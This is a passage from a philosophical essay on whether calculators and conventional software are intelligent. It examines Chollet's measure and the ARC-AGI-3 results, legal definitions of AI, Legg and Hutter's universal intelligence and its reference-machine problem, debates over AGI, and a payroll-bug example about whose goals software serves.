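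### Skill and the learning of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, gave a more precise account of what the definition leaves out. He thinks AI researchers have confused intelligence with skill, which is how well a system does a task. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at tasks that are new to it.

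Suppose three people learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well. Anna took 3 rounds to reach that level and Ben took 300. Carla also took 3, but she grew up playing a game with nearly the same rules. Chollet would say that Anna showed the most intelligence, because she needed less practice than Ben and less prior knowledge than Carla.

Chollet's measure has a term for each part of this comparison. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution was in the system before it started, as it was in Carla. Experience is how much information the system took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond the ones it practised on. Roughly, the measure divides generalisation difficulty by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, then averages the result over all the tasks in some range, counting only tasks at which the system reaches the required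 level of skill.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, says he has never heard of anyone measuring generalisation. Statisticians do something similar when they check how well a model performs on data it didn't learn from. Chollet's measure is much harder to compute because it depends on the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method exists for finding that program. People therefore use his formula mainly as a guide for designing tests.

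A calculator loses its superiority over people under this measure. It multiplies almost perfectly, but it scores zero because it never acquires a skill. Its designers built in the whole procedure, it doesn't improve with experience, and no multiplication requires it to go beyond what it can already do.

Suppose a government changes the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 38. A payroll clerk reads a memo and does the next week's wages correctly. The payroll program goes on using 40 until a programmer edits it. After that, the program may apply the new rule better than the clerk does, but only because the programmer learned the rule. On Chollet's account, the program's new skill comes from the programmer's intelligence, which the firm paid for.

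The distinction between having a skill and learning quickly seems to explain why it is odd to call a calculator more intelligent than a person at multiplication. It also fits much of what we say about people. We can call a bookkeeper with forty years of practice highly skilled without implying that she learns quickly, and we can call a child bright when he has hardly any skills yet.

But Chollet's measure can be too strict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems pass easily. It says Chollet's approach runs the opposite risk, because its tests may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle.

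### The ARC-AGI-3 results

The first of those tests was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Chollet wanted every task to be new to whoever took the test, so that nobody could pass by memorising. He also wanted everyone to start with the same knowledge, so he built the puzzles on basic ideas about things like objects, shapes and numbers that he assumes people are born with.

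The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring worked when the test came out in March 2026. The score for a level is the number of actions a person needed, divided by the number the AI needed, and then squared. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the AI gets 1 per cent. An AI that needs fewer actions than the person gets no bonus. People with no special preparation had solved all 135 environments, yet the best AI system scored 0.37 per cent.

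One result from March shows the difference between skill and learning. Testers gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a harness, which is software that passes information to a model and carries out its choices. People had written this harness by hand for a particular game. The model using it scored 97.1 per cent on a game known to the people who wrote it and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The harness gave the model roughly what a programmer gives a payroll program, a method that a person had worked out in advance.

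Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, nearly four times the previous record. On 3 September 2026 came the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the tests. They depend a great deal on the conditions:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Only the notes it chooses to write | Its earlier reasoning, condensed when it gets long |
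| Best score of GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | about $26,000 | about $19,000 |

Both scores are for games that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI had complained about those conditions in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its complaint seems reasonable, because a person playing one of these games also remembers what she was thinking a minute ago.

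With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in this kind of efficiency even after AI systems learned to finish the games. It tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and calculated the median only from those who completed the level.

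The results suggest that Chollet's criterion separates calculators from at least some current AI. A calculator can't play these games, and neither could Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Astra can work out the rules of a game it has never seen and then win it, often in fewer moves than a person.

A sceptic could reply that ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of what Chollet's definition requires. Counting actions shows how much experience of the game a player needed but leaves out what the player learned beforehand, and a model like Astra has learned from far more text than anyone could read. A company can also train its models on similar puzzles, which would make them more like Carla than Anna. There is some evidence that this happened with Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that the foundation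 doesn't run, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this fits training on the genre, though his results can't show what Anthropic did.

Efficiency also depends on what we count. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found systems of similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold when cost was included. Astra uses fewer actions than a typical person but much more money. ARC Prize paid its human players about $18 for each game they attempted and finished, while Astra's $26,000 would come to more than $190 a game even if it had covered all 135 environments.

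None of this makes the calculator more intelligent by Chollet's measure, because the calculator doesn't learn. The sceptic's points probably make Astra a good deal less intelligent by that measure, but they don't reduce its intelligence to zero. ARC Prize itself says that Astra isn't AGI and that its own games are far more limited than the real world.

The history of ARC-AGI-3 should still make us cautious about using it to separate intelligent systems from ordinary software. In March, models that could already hold a conversation and write working programs scored less than 1 per cent, yet few people would have concluded that they were no more intelligent than a calculator. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system can't learn, though a high score on new games is fairly good evidence that it can.

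### What counts as AI in law

Legislators who want to regulate AI have to define it, because companies need to know whether the rules apply to their software. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a definition that many governments took as a starting point. It covered machine-based systems that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A payroll program fits this definition, because it decides how much tax to take from somebody's wages and so influences a real environment.

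In their 2019 American Scientist article, the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis objected to an OECD report for counting any software as AI, partly because this credited AI with all progress in computing. They rank machines by what the machines can learn. They put automation, such as thermostats, autopilots and factory robots, at the bottom and don't count it as machine intelligence, because it can't learn any new action. Chollet would draw the lowest line in much the same place. They conclude from the ranking that no machine built so far has any intelligence, which is strange because, as they point out, the ranking doesn't rely on any definition of intelligence.

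The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the European Union used nearly the same wording in its AI Act of 2024. An AI system now had to be one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A payroll program turns hours into wages, but it doesn't infer how to do this, because a programmer has already written the rules. According to the introductory part of the Act, the definition shouldn't cover systems that automatically carry out rules written solely by people, and a system's capacity to infer must go beyond basic data processing.

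In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on what this meant. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The guidelines exclude four kinds of software from the definition. One is basic data processing, which includes databases that sort and filter records and ordinary spreadsheets without AI features. Another is software that relies on classical heuristics, or fixed rules of thumb. The Commission's example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula. The other two are simple prediction, such as forecasting a price from its past average, and some well-established methods of mathematical optimisation.

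These exclusions keep out most conventional software, but the boundary is not very clear. The Commission admits that some of the optimisation methods can infer, but excludes them because they don't go beyond basic data processing. It also counts some rule-based systems as AI, including early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which drew conclusions from knowledge that human experts had supplied. MYCIN would therefore probably qualify, while a chess program built like Deep Blue probably would not, although people wrote the rules for both.

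The legal test doesn't depend on how well a system performs. The Act counts a bad spam filter that has learned from examples as an AI system but excludes a perfect calculator. Two payroll programs could even print identical payslips and be classified differently, because one applies a programmer's formula and the other has learned from old payslips how to work out the wages. Block would have recognised the principle, since the programs differ in how they arrive at the figures, but the Act doesn't call either of them intelligent.

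## The case that intelligence requires breadth

Unlike Block and the EU's legislators, Legg and Hutter (2007) don't mind how a program arrives at its answers. In *Universal Intelligence*, which sets out their measure in full, they say that what matters in practice is how well something works. They would call even Block's machine intelligent if its gigantic list of answers could solve a huge range of problems.

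Some people who accept the goal-based definition of intelligence still deny that a machine with one skill is intelligent, however good it is. They think that people who apply the definition to a calculator go wrong by testing it on a single goal. Legg and Hutter argue that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had done a lot of work on it.

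### The formula

Legg and Hutter turned "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), added up over all environments μ

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score, π is the agent and μ is one environment. The environment also supplies the goal. At each step it sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent has to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent instead, but this would have limited each agent to one goal, like a payroll program. They compare their solution to animal training. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog in words but can use treats to teach it many different tricks.

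V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The total can never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter use the expected reward because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets only the notes they say yes to. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive by luck, but luck has little influence on an average over many environments.

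K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) turns this length into a weight that halves with every extra bit. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

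The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. Nobody can calculate it exactly because, like Chollet's measure, it depends on shortest programs. Legg and Hutter therefore offer the formula as a definition of intelligence and say a practical test could only approximate it with a sample of environments.

The measure can still rank some agents. Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. A much cruder program ranks higher. It records which actions brought a reward after each observation, repeats the best one nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

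Legg and Hutter don't say where people rank on their measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. Someone who adopts the measure because it ranks a calculator below people therefore can't be sure that it will rank every machine below them.

### A calculator against a person

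In an invented example with three environments, a calculator is perfect at arithmetic but useless at a maze and a game, while a person is fairly good at all three.

| | Arithmetic | Maze | Game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program, K | 5 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | |
| Weight, 2^(−K) | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Calculator's expected reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Person's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |
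| Calculator's weighted reward | 0.031 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Person's weighted reward | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.172 |

The calculator scores higher on arithmetic, but the person's total is more than five times as high. Even if the person got every sum wrong, their total would still be higher than the calculator's, because the maze and the game alone contribute 0.144.

Hauser asks how many other abilities a thing needs before its calculating counts as thinking. Legg and Hutter's measure sets no minimum for intelligence. A calculator gets some credit for its arithmetic, and every further ability raises its score.

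A phone with ten thousand apps has a very wide range of abilities, and it would score higher than a calculator in Legg and Hutter's framework if it could pick the right app for each environment. But the phone's owner usually picks the app, whereas an agent in the framework isn't told which problem it is facing.

### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. One computer might have a built-in command for a task that takes many instructions on another.

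Suppose a second reference machine makes arithmetic very easy to describe and the other two environments harder, so that K is 1 for arithmetic, 6 for the maze and 7 for the game. The weights become 1/2, 1/64 and 1/128. The calculator scores 0.500. The person gets 0.450 from arithmetic but less than 0.02 from the maze and the game together, for a total of 0.468. The calculator now counts as more intelligent, although neither has changed.

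Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change like this. Switching machines alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A change that size hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a file a million bits long, but the formula puts K in an exponent, so a few bits can make a big difference. In the example, a change of four bits multiplies the weight of arithmetic by 16.

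Leike and Hutter later showed how serious the problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, will score as close as we like to the maximum on some reference machine.

Their method would also work for a calculator. Imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does exactly what a calculator would do. After the first departure, it never gives any reward again, a condition that Leike and Hutter call "hell". We then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it gets nearly all the weight. The other environments have too little weight to matter, so hardly anything can score better than a calculator.

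AIXI is a theoretical agent, too demanding for any real computer, that by definition gets the highest score on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that it can score close to zero on a different machine, because its first move may trap it in a state with no further reward in the environment that carries the most weight. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

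Defenders can reply that these reference machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of very capable agents. But nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find the machines that others can imitate most easily, but his procedure doesn't converge on an answer.

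Another proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, some standard machine using a short program. Leike and Hutter object that somebody still has to choose the standard machine. The proposal also seems least effective at excluding machines rigged to favour simple devices, such as calculators. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, the program that imitates a rigged machine has to be longer if the agent that machine favours is more complicated.

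A better defence is that the calculator wins only under an extreme choice of weights. Its lead over the person at arithmetic is only 0.1, so a tenth of the weight on arithmetic must exceed the person's total weighted score elsewhere. This is easy to arrange with two other environments, but if we include all the simple environments in which a person can work out what to do, the weights would have to come from a machine designed around arithmetic. The objection therefore gives little reason to rate calculators as more intelligent than people. It is stronger when both agents have many abilities, as a person and a language model do, because reasonable people could choose weights that favour either one.

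### Superiority in every domain

The choice of weights doesn't matter if one agent does better than another at everything. Similarly, to decide whether Oslo or Tokyo is more expensive, we have to decide how much rent should count compared with food, unless every item costs more in one city.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring breadth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he says it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest." *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes this definition, along with a passage in which Bostrom says calculators are better than us at arithmetic, much as bats are at interpreting sonar. He expects software to overtake us at more and more specific tasks, but he thinks some profound issues arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence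 to replace people "across the board".

The words "of interest" are important because Leike and Hutter proved that, if we count every environment a computer could simulate, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in at least one. Their proof constructs an environment that, once two agents act differently, rewards one forever and never rewards the other again. Even a superintelligence would do worse than a calculator in an environment built to reward calculators. Most people would agree to exclude that environment, but we have to decide which environments we care about before we can say that one agent is better at everything.

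Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make the same distinction without a formula. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, notes that over thirty years people won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever in human brains made this possible, along with agriculture, novels and military campaigns. Chess programs are already superhuman in one narrow domain, and they ask what would happen if machines outperformed us in every domain. They don't think the answer depends on a definition, just as a forest fire can burn someone who doesn't understand the chemistry of burning.

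They are probably right that we can worry about such a machine without defining intelligence. But their approach is less helpful for a machine that is far better than people at some important things and worse at others. They would have to ask which abilities give a machine power over the world, and they couldn't answer that by counting the domains in which it outperforms people.

### Is there a single scale?

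In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so ranking it is a mistake and "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways.

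Kelly is willing to say that "your calculator is a genius in math" because this concerns only one dimension of intelligence. People who count calculators as more intelligent than humans at arithmetic could accept almost everything he says about arithmetic. But they couldn't conclude from his view that machines more intelligent than people are nothing new, because he denies that anything is more intelligent than people overall.

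Kelly's conclusion is too strong. He says we don't call Google's search engine superhuman, despite its enormous memory, because we can do many things better than it can. This suggests that we could sensibly call a machine superhuman if we did nothing better. Kelly argues that no such machine will exist, since engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose device can't beat specialised ones at their own jobs. That may be true, but a machine doesn't have to beat every specialised device to beat people. A general machine that multiplied more slowly than a calculator could still be much faster than we are, and it could also use a calculator.

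Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against the single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when the goals and environments are more varied. They accept that breadth matters but deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. Suppose somebody lists every kind of task, gives each a weight and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number. Leike and Hutter found much the same problem in a formula that Legg and Hutter had designed to avoid human bias.

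Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that people are narrower than we tend to think. We can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or sense electric fields in water, and we would achieve very little at the bottom of the sea. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. An image classifier might be more accurate than people on most photographs and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think such an error is no better evidence of low general intelligence than our susceptibility to optical illusions. Similarly, a high IQ test score doesn't show that a machine can do the other things that high-scoring people can usually do.

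This view ranks the calculator below people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than we are "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and the same must be true of calculators. A map of the world has to distort either shapes or areas, but every reasonable map shows Russia as bigger than Belgium. Similarly, we can be confident that the calculator ranks below people without having an exact ranking of dolphins, people and language models.

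### What "more intelligent at its assigned goals" adds

If intelligence means breadth, being "more intelligent" at one task seems to mean only being better at it. We can use Legg and Hutter's formula to compare the calculator and the person at arithmetic alone by dropping the other environments. The weight on arithmetic is the same for both, so the comparison comes down to their performance at arithmetic, which is 1 for the calculator and 0.9 for the person.

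Calling software intelligent can also mislead, because people normally take the word as a guide to performance on other tasks. The psychologist Arthur Jensen called intelligence a general factor that runs through all types of performance. An employer who hears that an applicant is highly intelligent expects her to learn the firm's stock system quickly, even if nobody has tested her on it. That is a fair guess about a person, but a machine's skill at calculation or chess is no guide to how it will do on other tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human intelligence tests, which already defines it.

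Calling software more intelligent than people at its assigned goal means more when the goal is broad. "Multiply these numbers" covers one kind of situation, but "pay the staff correctly" covers many. An employee might leave without telling anyone, or a manager might enter 400 hours instead of 40. If we treat each of these situations as a separate environment, being more intelligent at payroll means coping with more of them, rather than printing more correct payslips in a normal week.

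But on this reading, the claim about ordinary software is harder to defend. A payroll program handles only the situations its programmers thought of. If a weekly timesheet lists 400 hours, a competent clerk can notice that a week doesn't have that many and call the manager, even if no one has told her to. The program may still produce better results overall, since most weeks are normal and it handles those very well, but the clerk would be more intelligent at payroll in the sense that requires breadth.

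People who say that conventional software is more intelligent than we are at its assigned goals could mean either that it does the task better or that it copes with a wider range of situations within the task. Software often does do the task better, but we can say so without the word "intelligent". Most payroll programs probably don't cope with a wider range of situations than people do.

### Where current AI falls

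Requiring breadth easily excludes calculators, but whether it excludes language models is less clear. In February 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current AI already has human-level general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on a philosophy news site, gives their starting point as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say there is no exact threshold, but that people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly "lacks it, despite superhuman ability at calculations."

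Chen and his co-authors describe three levels of evidence rather than one decisive test, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego. The lowest level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people make. Chen and his co-authors think leading language models already meet the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because we don't demand it of each other.

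They also reject several requirements that would exclude language models. A machine doesn't need a body, they argue, because we would call an alien intelligent even if we had only talked to it by radio. It also doesn't need to learn as fast as a child, because a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet would disagree about the chess masters, since he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

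Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous article, noticed a problem with the argument about bodies. Chen and his co-authors measure AI against the tasks that people can do, some of which require control of a body, but they accuse critics who mention these physical tasks of bias towards humans. Story says the alien on the radio may well be intelligent but wouldn't have general intelligence as the commentary defines it. Chen and his co-authors could answer that moving around isn't a cognitive task, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel would dispute this. They think that grasping an object with five fingers or making out shapes in a cluttered room takes intelligence. Whether language models can do "almost all" cognitive tasks depends partly on whether these count as cognitive tasks.

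Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and then at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that claims like this one confuse high scores on benchmarks, which are often easy to game, with flexibility in the real world. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), a blog post about the dispute, reports Capraro's view that general intelligence originally meant robustness, generalisation and reliability, and that doing well on benchmarks is different from being able to handle something new.

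Both sides of this dispute require breadth, but they measure it differently. Chen and his co-authors count the fields in which a model performs well. Their critics look at how it performs in situations that nobody prepared it for. A model could pass exams in law, medicine and physics because it was trained on thousands of similar questions, yet fail at an ordinary job that no exam covers. The critics have a good point about method, but GPT-6 Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3 weakens their conclusion, at least for games.

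Capraro also objects that completely different processes can produce the same output. Vannacci (2026) makes a similar objection in *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*. He says we know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and that this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence, whereas we have no such explanation for people. But knowing what engineers trained a model to do is different from knowing how it solves a particular problem, and Vannacci accepts that the models are too complex for anyone to trace their steps easily. His argument also doesn't depend on breadth, since he could make it about a machine that did everything better than we do.

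A chart with one axis for skill and another for breadth describes these systems better than a single score. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) mentions one such scheme, published by Morris and colleagues in 2024. They rated the leading language models of the time as "Emerging AGI" and said that no system in use had reached the next level, "Competent AGI". Newer models would probably rank higher. A calculator would be near the top for skill and near the bottom for breadth. The language models of 2026 have far more breadth than any conventional program, but their skill varies so much from task to task that each would need many points on the chart.

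## Whose goal a program serves, and what a bug changes

We can rate a program's skill only after deciding what it should achieve. This is easy for a calculator, because its designers and users nearly always want the answer that is correct under the rules of arithmetic. But the designers and users of payroll software can want different results, and then whether the program does better than a clerk depends on whose goal we use to judge them.

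### A thousand payslips

Suppose a firm's payroll program prints 1,000 payslips in a month. A bug makes it drop the last hour of any shift that runs past midnight, so 12 of the payslips are wrong. The government has also just lowered the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 38. Nobody has updated the program's specification, so the program underpays 200 other employees by following it correctly. A clerk who knows about the new rule does the same payslips by hand. She makes 30 random mistakes, 6 of them on the payslips of those 200 employees and none on the 12 that the bug affects.

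| What counts as a correct payslip | Program's score | Clerk's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the code produces | 1,000 | 764 |
| What the specification requires | 988 | 776 |
| What the firm lawfully owes | 788 | 970 |

Judged by the specification, the clerk loses 30 points for her mistakes and another 194 for correctly applying a rule it leaves out. If the code is the standard, she loses 12 more for paying the night workers correctly.

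If a program's goal is to do whatever its code specifies, every program achieves its goal perfectly. A program that paid everybody nothing would also score 1,000, because it would do exactly what its code specified. Under this standard, the claim that software outperforms people would be true by definition.

The program is 212 payslips ahead of the clerk when judged by the specification, but 182 behind when judged by the law. If the missing rule had affected fewer than 18 people, the program would have won by both standards. The choice of standard may therefore make little difference for software whose specification is up to date, which is perhaps why people overlook it.

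Different people have reasons to prefer different standards. A supplier defending itself against a complaint will judge the program by the specification it agreed with the firm, while an employee who is missing two hours of overtime pay will judge it by whether the pay is correct. McCarthy's definition refers to goals "in the world", so it seems to fit the employee's standard better.

The program follows its specification when it ignores the overtime rule, so the missing rule isn't a bug. Yet the missing rule makes 200 payslips wrong, while the bug affects only 12. Counting a program's bugs is therefore a poor way to measure how well it serves the people who depend on it.

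### Can software malfunction?

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) defend a view that comes close to taking the code as the standard. They distinguish two ways a product can go wrong. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than we can fairly expect from products of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions, because it sometimes fails when other motors of the same model would start the car. A product misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats. They don't count a petrol car's exhaust as a misfunction, since petrol cars can't run without producing it, but they think people may judge it differently as cleaner cars become common.

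Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. All the copies follow the same instructions, so if the hardware works, none of them can be less reliable than the others. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, it answers 7. Strictly speaking, they say, we should judge each copy against addition, and by that standard it works perfectly and the error is the programmer's.

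They also deny that a single copy can misfunction, because a harmful side effect will appear in every copy. They allow only that one program misfunctions compared with another that does the same job without the side effect. If only one word processor existed and it kept restarting, they would compare it with a possible one that didn't.

Some programmers think about their own work this way. A post on the blog Entropic Thoughts describes software as pure design, which can contain errors but can't fail. If the ink on a printed design fades, the fault is in the paper copy.

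Even on this view, the payroll program is worse than its score of 1,000 suggests. Floridi and colleagues still want engineers to ask whether a design satisfies its specification, and whether the specification satisfies the intention behind it. The payroll program's bug is a mismatch between the design and the specification, and the missing overtime rule is a mismatch between the specification and what the firm wanted. Their argument attributes these faults to the people who designed the program instead of to the copy, but the payslips are just as wrong. The score of 1,000 shows only that the firm's copy works like every other copy.

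In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reject even this limited claim. They think it rests on the false assumptions that software is a self-contained unit and that engineers use it to control everything a machine does. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and other programs help to create and run it. For example, a payroll program might round differently at two firms because they have installed different versions of another program it relies on. Its performance would then vary even though no hardware had failed and no designer had made an error. In a summary of the paper, de Haas and Houkes say that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have seen it coming.

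They are probably right about modern software. Whether we call the error a malfunction makes little difference when we score the program against the clerk, since an employee who is owed $950 and receives $900 is $50 short either way. It matters more for deciding who deserves the blame, and perhaps who deserves the credit when the payslip is right.

### The intentional stance

The goals in the payroll example all come from people. One reader who discussed Schaffer's drill press thought this was true of machines in general. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead asked when it helps to treat a system as if it had goals.

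The textbook chapter *The Intentional Stance* uses a chess program to explain Dennett's three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance would predict the computer's next move by working out what the electricity will do in its circuits. Someone taking the design stance would rely on how its makers built it to work. Someone taking the intentional stance would assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, then work out which move would be best. A human opponent in the middle of a game has time only for the intentional stance.

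Dennett set out the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971). As the philosopher Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), anything counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict what it does by assuming it will behave rationally. We don't need to know first whether it really has beliefs or desires.

McCarthy held a similar view and applied it to much simpler machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he says that ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. His standard example was a thermostat. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a series of blog posts on his work, lists the three beliefs a thermostat can have: the room is too hot, too cold, or OK. Its one goal is for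 the room to be OK.

John Searle thought McCarthy's claim was ridiculous. In a passage that appears in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his all-time favourite exaggerated claim for the computer. But McCarthy claimed less than Searle's mockery suggests. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so a thermostat could have a belief about the temperature without having any other mental quality. He also thought that ascribing these qualities is most straightforward for thermostats but most useful for systems whose structure we know little about.

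McCarthy explained why even someone who has a program's complete code might want to talk about its beliefs. The program's state may be hard to observe, and simulating the program might be a billion times too slow. An engineer can also diagnose a fault as a false belief, then read only enough of the code to find where that belief comes from. A new technician would understand the payroll program's fault much faster from "It thinks overtime starts at 40 hours" than from pages of code.

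However, saying that the program has a false belief about overtime assumes that it wants to pay people what the law requires. We could equally say that it wants to apply a 40-hour threshold and succeeds. Both descriptions predict the same payslips, so the intentional stance can't be used to determine which standard in the payroll example is the program's own goal. We attribute the false belief to the program because we wanted it to pay people lawfully.

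By Sutton's test, a system has a goal if we understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. Matuschak attributes this test to Dennett. According to notes on Sutton's 2020 paper *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, he later added the test to McCarthy's definition. By this standard, a calculator seems to have a goal, at least for its users, who expect 56 when they type 7 × 8 and don't need to know about the circuits.

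But Sutton's contrast between outcomes and mechanisms leaves out the design stance. We can predict that the calculator will show 56 just as well by assuming that it works as its makers intended, without supposing that it wants anything. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) point out that some versions of the design stance also treat the designer as someone with intentions, while others don't. If we predict the calculator's output from what its designer intended, we are relying on the designer's goal.

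The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter condition for ascribing goals. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different things it senses. A physiological account of these movements probably wouldn't show what they have in common, but saying that the animal is looking for food does. A thermostat always responds the same way to the same kind of input. Its wiring already explains what its actions have in common, so by this standard it probably doesn't have a goal, and neither does a calculator.

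### Agents and devices

Whether it is useful to ascribe a goal to a system depends partly on who is asking, as Sutton's resident and technician show. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to replace this judgement with a calculation that compares two ways of describing what a system does. A device description states which output follows each input. An agent description states a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it.

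They start by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely. They then update on the system's behaviour using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the behaviour. D is the same for the device descriptions. In the most general version of the method, every extra bit of length halves a description's weight, as it does for environments in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

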